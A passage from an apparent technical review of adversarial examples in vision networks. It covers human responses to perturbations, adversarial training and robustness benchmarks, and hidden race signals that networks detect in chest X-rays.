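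Metamers show which images a network's activations fail to distinguish, but they don't show which features the network uses. A dog's shape and fur may produce the network's activations for a photograph of the dog, even if a carefully constructed noise pattern can produce the same activations. Such patterns almost never occur in ordinary photographs, so a network can have this flaw and still classify photographs by features that people would recognise.

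## Do people respond to these patterns at all?

A person who correctly names the object in an adversarial image may still have responded to the perturbation. The object usually provides so much evidence that a weak response to anything else would not change the answer. To detect such a response, experimenters have to reduce the object's influence. They can show the image very briefly or ask a question that the object does not help to answer.

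### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people on three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. The participant then pressed one of two buttons to name the category.

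The short exposure has two purposes. People make some mistakes even on clean images at this speed, so a small effect shows up as a change in accuracy, whereas with unlimited time nearly everyone would answer correctly. It also leaves the brain little time for feedback, in which later visual areas influence earlier ones. The networks in the study had no feedback, so the short exposure should make human vision more like theirs.

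Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so the researchers optimised each perturbation to mislead ten networks at once, because a perturbation that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead another system. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the image away from the point of gaze, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the usual limit, and people could see the changes on the screen. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that had not been used to make them.

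Visible noise might cause mistakes simply by spoiling the picture, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped perturbations had the same strength and texture but changed the two test networks' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, a team that included all seven of the original researchers, put the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023).

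Another condition tested whether the perturbation could steer people towards a particular answer. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the only buttons were "cat" and "dog". Both answers were wrong, so general damage to the picture would not favour either. In all three category pairs, people chose the answer targeted by the perturbation more than half the time. This bias was statistically significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

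The upside-down control is imperfect because an upright perturbation may cover the parts of an animal that distinguish it from the alternative. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 other people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with upside-down ones, so hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

### Two nearly identical images and no time limit

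Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations, which changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and had to choose which looked more like, for example, a cat. The original photograph might show an omelette, but it could not guide the choice because it was the same in both versions.

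The researchers ran three experiments of this kind, with nearly 400 people in each. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the average shift from 50% towards the version that networks rated as more like the target. It uses "cat" as the example target throughout.

| The two versions | Shift, in percentage points | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 | One version may look sharper |
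| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 | One version may look more distorted |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same picture pushed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 | People may interpret an odd question in different ways |

The comparison of "cat" with "truck" is the strictest of the three. Some blocks of trials asked which picture was more cat-like, and others asked which was more truck-like. Someone who always preferred the sharper or the more distorted picture would choose the same one both times and be right for only one question. The average can exceed 50% only if people's choices depend on the question.

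The bias was already present at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and grew with the budget. At 2/255, people in the strictest experiment chose the predicted image 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. If every answer were either a coin toss or determined by the perturbation, the perturbation would have determined 4% of the human answers and about 71% of the network's.

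### How a bias can be reliable when nobody sees a cat

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Google DeepMind's account of this research, that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Those choices could still be biased, because the task measures a difference between two images rather than what either image appears to show.

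Suppose a photograph of a vase gives a viewer's visual system a score of −5 for "cat", and a perturbation raises it to −4.95. If the viewer has to name the object, the change is irrelevant, because −4.95 is still overwhelming evidence against a cat. If the viewer has to choose which version looks more like a cat, the −5 cancels and only the 0.05 difference remains. Random variation in the visual system is much larger than 0.05, so the viewer chooses the perturbed version only slightly more than half the time. If the variation in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the rate is 52%.

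A bias this small is detectable only across many answers. Each participant gave 96 scored answers, or about 24 per budget if the budgets were equally common. The standard error for one person's 24 answers is about 10 percentage points, too large to detect a 2-point shift. For 389 people, the standard error is about half a point, so the same shift is nearly four standard errors from chance. The experiment can therefore show an influence on the group without identifying any one person as clearly affected.

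The original objects also remained easy to recognise. Participants made relatively few errors when they classified single images directly, even at 16/255. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone might exploit the bias on a large scale, perhaps to make a face look more trustworthy, but they tested only object and animal categories.

### Can people guess the machine's answer?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. For example, AlexNet labeled a round golden blob as a bagel.

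Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated how often the average participant matched it, which gives a very different impression.

| Pictures and choice | Guessing | Participants above chance | Average agreement |
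|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| Abstract patterns: machine's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| Abstract patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| Abstract patterns: name the picture, using the same 48 labels | 2.1% | 90% | 10.0% |
| Patterns like television static: match one of eight to a label | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |
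| Altered handwritten digits: choose another digit | 11.1% | 89% | 16.0% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise: two labels | 50% | 87% | 73.5% |
| Computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 50% | 83% | 59.6% |

The tasks with 48 labels show how the two measures can differ. Guessing produces one match in 48 on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing under this rule. The actual figures, 88% and 90%, are well above that, so the agreement is real. But none of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

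Agreement also varied greatly between pictures, and was no better than chance for 21 of the 48 when people had to guess the machine's label. A few pictures looked like the object the machine named, such as one of a chain-link fence. Others shared only a colour or a curve with it. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using these superficial resemblances to rule out unlikely answers, and ran five new experiments with about 200 people each.

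In one experiment, participants labelled ten of the abstract patterns, choosing from four options for each. When the three wrong options were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When the researchers chose wrong options that resembled the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%. For instance, the network's label for a glowing orange curve was "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network still gave its own label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 ImageNet classes available.

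The choice of images mattered just as much. For each of ten categories, a separate group picked the most and least convincing of five fooling images, all of which the network classified with the same confidence. New participants' answers matched the network's well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images by following a network's gradient from random noise. When people had to choose which of three such images matched a category, they performed at chance, and their performance was not significantly better than chance for any single image.

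People can disagree with networks even about misleading images that most networks label alike. Dujmović and colleagues showed people 20 such images, each given the same label by at least nine out of ten networks. When the wrong options also resembled the pictures, people chose the networks' label less often than they would have by guessing. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time.

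Both sets of answer options influence how well people do. Random alternatives let people succeed by noticing a rough resemblance, while alternatives chosen for their resemblance to the picture remove the cue that people were using. The experiments suggest that people can often find something in a fooling image that fits the machine's label, but seldom enough to single out that label. Zhou and Firestone describe this as the difference between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without appearing to be one. They argue that networks cannot express this distinction because they must always choose a label.

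The dispute mostly concerns patterns that people can plainly see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous perturbed panda, even in a forced choice, and suggested that limits of the eye might explain this. Veerabadran and colleagues later showed that faint perturbations, at 2/255, can bias people. Unlike the panda perturbation, however, theirs were designed to mislead several networks and to survive rotation and resizing.

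### Stronger effects from adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by computing perturbations on adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The photographs came from the nine categories of restricted ImageNet. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no mask, and chose among all nine categories, so the correct answer was always available.

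The most effective perturbations came from a network trained to resist changes with an L2 norm of up to 3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Perturbations from an ordinary network did not have this targeted effect, and neither did blending in a photograph from the target category within the same budget.

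The short exposure does not seem to explain these results, since viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. The effect also extended beyond the original photographs, with a success rate for targeted changes of 55% on pictures from the internet and social media and 70% when the starting image was random noise.

Gaziv and colleagues' budget of 30 is large by the usual standards for imperceptibility, though they call it small because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 and people can still recognise objects after random changes of that size. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, a budget of 30 changes each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. On the 0-to-255 scale it is 7,650, more than three times the largest L2 budget tested by Laidlaw and colleagues, whose participants noticed about half the changes at that budget.

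The experiment shows that people, like networks, are far more sensitive to some directions of change than to random noise of the same norm, but it does not show that an invisible change can make a dog look like a bird. However, people typically needed perturbations about twice as strong to make as many errors as a second adversarially trained network, which differed from the first only in its random starting point.

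The lack of a targeted effect from ordinary networks need not contradict the bias found by Veerabadran and colleagues, because the two tasks differ in what they can detect. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to name an object that was still in the picture, and used one network to make each perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues used several networks and a comparison in which the object cancels out, so they could detect an influence far too weak to change what someone calls the picture.

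Later work has examined brain activity instead of people's answers. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used models fitted to existing brain scans of people looking at natural scenes, focusing on regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. When the models were built on adversarially trained networks, perturbations pushed their responses in directions that resembled the regions' known preferences. This did not happen with standard networks. Most of the analyses used changes that a pilot test had found too small for people to detect. These responses came from models, and how real brain regions respond to the perturbations remains unknown.

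### Why a shared response does not mean shared features

These experiments show that some perturbations computed using networks also influence people in the predicted direction. To show that people and networks rely on the same features, researchers would also need to know which part of the perturbation each responds to, and whether each uses that part when classifying ordinary photographs.

A small overlap between what a person and a network respond to is enough to produce a measurable bias in the person's judgement. Suppose that judgement worked like the earlier linear classifier, with 150,528 weights of equal size. If the signs of the person's weights matched the network's for only 51% of the values, when chance alone would give 50%, the person would still respond nearly eight times as strongly to a gradient-sign perturbation computed on the network as to random noise.

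The method of making the perturbations also favours any overlap between people and networks, because a pattern that misleads six or ten networks at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one of them. People's response to such a pattern is therefore weak evidence about perturbations that fool only a single network, such as Nakkiran's.

One perturbation can also contain several patterns, and different observers may respond to different ones. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks and vision transformers at 16/255. People were asked which of two images looked more like the target, and they preferred those made with transformers, whose perturbations contained more edges. Their preference for individual images rose slightly with the difference in edge strength (correlation 0.16). People may therefore have responded partly to faint contours,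 while the networks also responded to fine texture that people ignored. Across the three main experiments, how much an image biased people was only weakly related to how much it affected a separate network (correlations 0.13 to 0.29).

Comparisons on other images are also evidence against equating the two. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared the signals for telling categories apart in networks and in two visual areas of macaque brains. Nine adversarially trained networks agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.69, but their correlation with the monkeys' brains was 0.27, slightly lower than for other networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik and Sipper, 2026) found that robust classifiers predicted human participants' choices less accurately than other participants'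 majority answers did.

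## Does training against invisible changes make a classifier see as people do?

Adversarial training is a defence in which a network learns from images that an attack has perturbed, so that it gives the same answer despite small changes that rarely alter what people see. If the network differs from human vision because it relies on fragile patterns, removing that reliance might make it classify images much as people do.

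### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss low. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f_θ is the network, x is an image and y is its correct label. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

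Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks this way with a budget of 8/255. In its basic form, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 labelled images.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
3. Run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss on each image.
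4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
5. Shift the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next batch needs new perturbations because the old ones were computed for the old parameters. With the attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. PGD is also not guaranteed to find the perturbation that maximizes the loss, so a trained network may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

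Bartoldson and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, which adds the loss on the clean image to β times a measure of how much the perturbation changes the network's output. A larger β makes the network more stable but less accurate on clean images. They set β to 5.

### Why resistance can cost accuracy

A linear classifier shows which features adversarial training removes. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε can reduce y·s by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Suppose feature i tends to point towards the correct label, with y·xᵢ averaging μᵢ > 0. Each unit of positive weight on it then adds an average of μᵢ to y·s on clean images, but only μᵢ − ε under attack. If μᵢ is smaller than ε, that weight lowers y·s on average under attack, so adversarial training pushes it to zero.

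In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features and one visible feature, a classifier trained this way would use only the visible one. Accuracy under attack would rise from below 1% to 95%, but accuracy on clean images would fall from more than 99.9% to 95%.

No such formula exists for a deep network, but Ilyas and colleagues argue that the adversarial loss has the same effect there, because it penalises any combination of features that an attacker can alter to indicate the wrong label. They call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon" because the preference for a visible tail over an equally predictive but fragile pattern comes from people, not from the training procedure.

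In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much less accurate 186 adversarially trained networks are than ordinary networks on clean images. The table covers the networks for which he found an ordinary counterpart of the same design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Networks compared | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
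| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

These figures may understate how much robust training reduces accuracy. Many robust networks learned from more images than their counterparts did, and the ImageNet counterparts used an older training recipe that gives lower accuracy than newer ones.

### Is the trade-off inevitable?

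The linear classifier loses accuracy only because its visible feature is wrong for 5% of images. If that feature always matched the label, the classifier could ignore the weak features without losing accuracy. Robustness therefore has to reduce accuracy only when the robust features in an image are not enough to identify its class. People recognise most objects in photographs and are hardly affected by these perturbations, which suggests that robust features are usually enough.

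Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together over the past few years, which counts against a fixed trade-off between them. An early edition of the public ranking, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists the 2018 network that made PGD training popular at 87.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 44.0% under attack. The best network by Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under attack.

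Larger networks explain some of that gain, but networks of a single design have improved too. The later tables of *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, list WideResNet-28-10 with several kinds of training. A 2019 version scored 89.7% on clean images and 59.5% under attack. A 2023 version, trained with artificial images from a diffusion model, scored 92.4% and 67.3%. With ordinary training, the same design scores 94.8% and 0%. A shortage of training images may therefore explain part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack.

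Another approach is to combine the outputs of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, as a method called MixedNUTS does. On ImageNet, it scores 81.5% on clean images and 58.5% under attack, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large vision transformer, alone. MixedNUTS is therefore 2.6 points more accurate on clean images and 1.1 points less accurate under attack, but it has to run both networks.

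Bunzel found two robust networks that were more accurate on clean images than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points, though one of the counterparts had a related design rather than the same one. Every robust network on the list is still less accurate than the best ordinary networks of any design, by at least 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 9.5 points on ImageNet, but nothing proves that this gap is unavoidable for photographs.

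### How robust are the best classifiers?

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a network correctly classified 58% of 50 images under a simple PGD attack, but 52% of the same images under two stronger attacks. A published figure is therefore an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on every image. It also accepts results from *adaptive attacks*, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The ranking excludes most defences that rely on randomness or hide their gradients, since these methods often make an attack harder to compute without making the network more stable. Such care is needed because three published defences in the early edition had a robust accuracy below 0.3%.

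The table gives the most robust network for each setting in the later tables, with ordinary networks for comparison.

| Dataset and network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | L∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust | L∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
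| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | L∞, 4/255 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, most robust | L∞, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The ImageNet budget is only half the usual CIFAR-10 one, yet attacks still defeat the best network on four images in ten.

Progress on the ranking has slowed. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between the 2018 network and late 2020, then by about 8 points by 2024. The newest networks on the list still dated from 2024 when Bunzel collected his data for a July 2026 paper. He reports a top CIFAR-10 score of 75.3% for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. Croce and colleagues list a MeanSparse network of the same design at 73.1%, and the discrepancy is unexplained. Better networks may exist outside the ranking, which includes only those that researchers submit or its maintainers add.

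### How far could more computing power go?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, then fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Less realistic training images raise B and E, so the researchers also varied the quality of the image generator.

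The fit suggested that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, had been too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the record holder. The team used more computation to train the network that scored 73.7%.

The formula predicts that further scaling will raise robust accuracy only to about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the researchers estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The 73.7% network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the fitted curve to about a billion times as much computation. It also assumes that training methods stay the same. The estimate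 of the computation needed is best read as a reason to look for better methods, and the 90% ceiling would be doubtful if it rested on the curve alone.

### Attacked images that people also misjudge

A small human study gave some independent support for the ceiling. Under AutoAttack, the 73.7% network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team labelled these attacked images and then the clean originals, rating their confidence as high or low each time. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked images.

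The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and each of them did at least 21% better on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team called an attacked image valid if two of the four observers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and the pictures clearly show objects of that class. One attacked image of a horse, for example, no longer looks like a horse. People could not confidently identify anything in the rest.

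Invalid images account for only 28% of the network's failures. In the rest, the original object was still recognisable by the team's rule. With the invalid images removed, the network scores 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%, so a gap of 17 points remains. Some of the 727 images were probably unclear before the attack, since the observers also made mistakes on the originals. Three people from one laboratory are also too few to estimate the ceiling precisely, especially with 32-by-32-pixel images.

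### Signs that robust networks are closer to human vision

The deceptive images are striking because AutoAttack only searches for a change within the budget that makes the network misclassify the image, and has no term that favours a recognisable object. On an ordinary network the result usually looks like faint noise, but on this robust network it sometimes looked like an animal of the wrong class.

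Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation based on their analysis of two normally distributed classes. An ordinary classifier's gradient is weighted towards directions in which the images vary little, even if the classes hardly differ there. In the earlier example with one broad and one narrow direction, this gradient makes an angle of 84° with the line joining the two class averages, so following it barely moves an image towards the other class's average. After adversarial training with the budget used in that example, the angle is about 41°, so a perturbation changes an image much more in the way the classes differ.

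Their robustified photographs show the same contrast. The researchers made each one by changing an unrelated starting image so that a network's activations would match those for a target photograph. The result looked like the target when the network was adversarially trained, but still looked more like the starting image when the network was an ordinary one.

Other results suggest that this training brings classifiers closer to human perception. Perturbations made using robust networks can change what people report seeing, and images sampled from the regions that the most robust networks assign to a class sometimes resemble animals. Reznik and Sipper also describe a 2020 experiment that compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. The researchers built images that the two networks labeled differently, and people tended to choose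 the robust network's label.

The resemblance is only partial, however. In the noise-masking study, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 relied on the widest band of spatial frequencies of any network, and so was the least like people. Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones in fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but fog mainly alters the low frequencies that adversarially trained networks depend on.

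### Images built to make robust classifiers disagree

All this evidence concerns what networks respond to. Reznik and Sipper tested where robust networks place the boundary between categories, using images on which two of them give opposite answers. If one network's categories match people's, people should agree with its answers.

The study used four ImageNet classifiers trained against image changes of up to 4/255: the convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L. The classifiers' robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 photographs ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

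The images came from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of class labels into a picture. For each pair of classifiers f and g, a search program looked for an input to BigGAN whose picture x minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

This sum is low only when f gives a high probability to class A and g gives a high probability to class B. The program tried 22 inputs per round, for up to 500 rounds, and concentrated each new round around the best inputs from the last. The pictures stayed object-like because the program searched through BigGAN's inputs instead of changing pixels directly. When the 2020 experiment changed pixels directly to make robust networks disagree, people often could not recognise anything in the results.

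The images covered eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship, which gave 56 ordered pairs. With six pairs of classifiers and three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images. Four participants were excluded for careless answers. The remaining 60 each judged 168 images, and ten people judged each image. They chose between the two disputed classes without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

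| Predictor of a participant's answer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101, on images built with it | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, on images built with it | 50.8% |
| Swin-L, on images built with it | 49.3% |
| ViT-B, on images built with it | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The classifiers scored low even on images that people found clear. When all ten participants agreed on an image, the four classifiers matched them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The classifiers also matched 48.0% to 52.6% of the answers that participants called certain, while the other participants' majority answers matched at least 92.6% of them.

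A finer measure, which also included how confident the people and the classifiers were, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both small but statistically significant. Neither transformer's score differed reliably from 0.

### Why the scores were near 50%

Much of this result comes from how the images were selected. Two classifiers give opposite answers to each image, and the participant has to choose between those answers, so every response matches one classifier and contradicts the other. Each of the four classifiers was used for half of the images, so their scores must average exactly 50%, whatever people answer.

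Selecting images on which classifiers disagree would have this effect even if the classifiers were very human-like. If two classifiers each agree with people on 99% of ordinary photographs and make their mistakes on different ones, a search for disagreements will find only photographs that one of them gets wrong. If each is wrong equally often in that set, each will agree with people on half of it.

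A single classifier could still have scored well, with the others scoring lower. When Reznik and Sipper simulated participants whose answers followed one classifier's outputs, with a realistic amount of disagreement between people, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real scores therefore show that none of the four matched people's categories clearly better than the others, but not that robust classifiers are no better than chance at predicting people in general.

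The team also tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that had not been used to make or choose the images. These give a fairer comparison because nothing fixed their average at 50%. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2%. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, 14.0 points above the classifiers' average (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The four original classifiers did about as well as the 17, at 64.6% to 72.0%, when each was tested on images built to divide the other three.

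Even 67.3% is probably lower than these classifiers would score on ordinary photographs, because images that some robust networks disagree on are likely to be hard for others with similar training. The 17 classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share a single non-human way of classifying the images. The study included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training had brought these classifiers closer to people.

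More robust classifiers were not reliably better at predicting people's responses. Across the 17 classifiers, agreement with participants did not correlate significantly with accuracy on clean images, accuracy under attack or number of parameters.

### Stability and categories are separate properties

Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only close to its training images. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 6, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The training therefore doesn't constrain a large region between a lion photograph and a golden retriever photograph, and the boundary there can differ considerably between two classifiers without either losing robust accuracy. The BigGAN images can lie in this region, and people still mostly agreed on what they saw in them.

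A classifier that categorizes images as people do can still get less than a perfect robustness score. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches the original label, even when the attack has made a horse look like something else. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, a classifier that answered exactly as the three observers did would have scored about 90% on the attacked images.

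## What hidden signals have classifiers found in medical images?

Neural networks have learned to use unaltered chest X-rays to predict a patient's race and which hospital took the image. Doctors do not normally recognise either from an X-ray. Some of the signals come from the patient's body, and others from the equipment or the way researchers collected the images. In several cases, nobody has identified the signal.

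### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained and tested networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using nine collections of scans. They treat race as a social category, distinct from genetic ancestry, so no single physical trait defines what the networks had to predict. Three of the collections contain chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images from a different US hospital system.

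The study measures performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients on chest X-rays, and only Black and White patients on the other images.

| Images | New patients, same collection | Other collections |
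|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

The hand figure is the least certain, because that collection has only 691 images and the paper also gives the result as 0.91. The chest X-ray results are much more certain. A network trained at one hospital system worked almost as well at another, so habits specific to one hospital cannot explain most of its performance, though habits that hospitals share still could.

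Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations. They gave simple classifiers information about the patients but no images, and they gave networks X-rays that lacked a suspected cue.

| Information available to the classifier | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
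| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas dimmed to hide bone | 0.95–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays of patients with no recorded disease | 0.91–0.95 |

None of the facts about patients predicted race nearly as well as the chest X-rays did, and removing cues from the images barely reduced the networks' accuracy. These results rule out each explanation as sufficient by itself, but not a combination of many weak cues, like the 10,000 barely informative features in the earlier example. Gichoya and colleagues accept that such a combination could explain part of the performance. They also acknowledge that dimming the bright areas may have left some bone in the images.

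A network trained on a dataset with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which fits less well. The main text does not discuss this drop. Disease may have contributed more to the other results than the table suggests, or the balanced dataset may have been smaller.

### Where in the image is the signal?

Gichoya and colleagues filtered the images from one hospital system and trained new networks on what remained, to see which spatial frequencies carry the signal. Networks trained on only the low frequencies performed well until the filter's diameter (twice the radius r used earlier) fell to about 10 and the images were badly degraded. Networks trained on only the high frequencies still performed well at a diameter of 100, even though the team's radiologists could not tell that these images were X-rays.

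Low contrast may partly explain why people saw nothing, as with the filtered ImageNet photographs. But the results show that no single range of frequencies contains all the information, so a filter that removed it would probably also remove what a doctor needs to see.

AUROC stayed above 0.95 as the images were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. The sixteen grey values in a 4 by 4 image cannot show a rib or a collarbone, but they might reflect the exposure or the patient's build or position in the frame.

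In *Reading Race*, the 2021 preprint of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues divided each chest X-ray into nine squares and trained networks to distinguish White patients from all others. Blanking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on only one square scored 0.87 to 0.88 for squares in the top row, 0.81 to 0.82 for those in the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 for those in the bottom row. The signal is therefore widespread but stronger near the shoulders and the tops of the lungs.

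Five radiologists also examined saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most influenced a network's prediction. They found no region that consistently indicated race. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions, AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

The study does not report testing whether radiologists could identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which is a different task from examining saliency maps. It relies on a widespread belief in the profession that identifying race this way is nearly impossible, but radiologists don't train to do it. There is strong evidence that the signal is unidentified, but weaker evidence that experts could not learn to see any of it.

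### How much do X-ray settings explain?

William Lotter offers a partial explanation in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). He found that how a hospital takes and processes an X-ray influences a network's predictions of race. If these methods differ on average between racial groups, a network can use the differences as a cue.

Gichoya and colleagues had considered this possibility. They noted that two of their hospital systems imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Networks trained on images from one type of equipment or one location also still predicted race well. But patients in the same hospital can have different kinds of X-ray. In a posteroanterior view, the beam enters through the back, usually while the patient stands. In an anteroposterior view, it enters through the front,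 often because the patient is too ill to stand.

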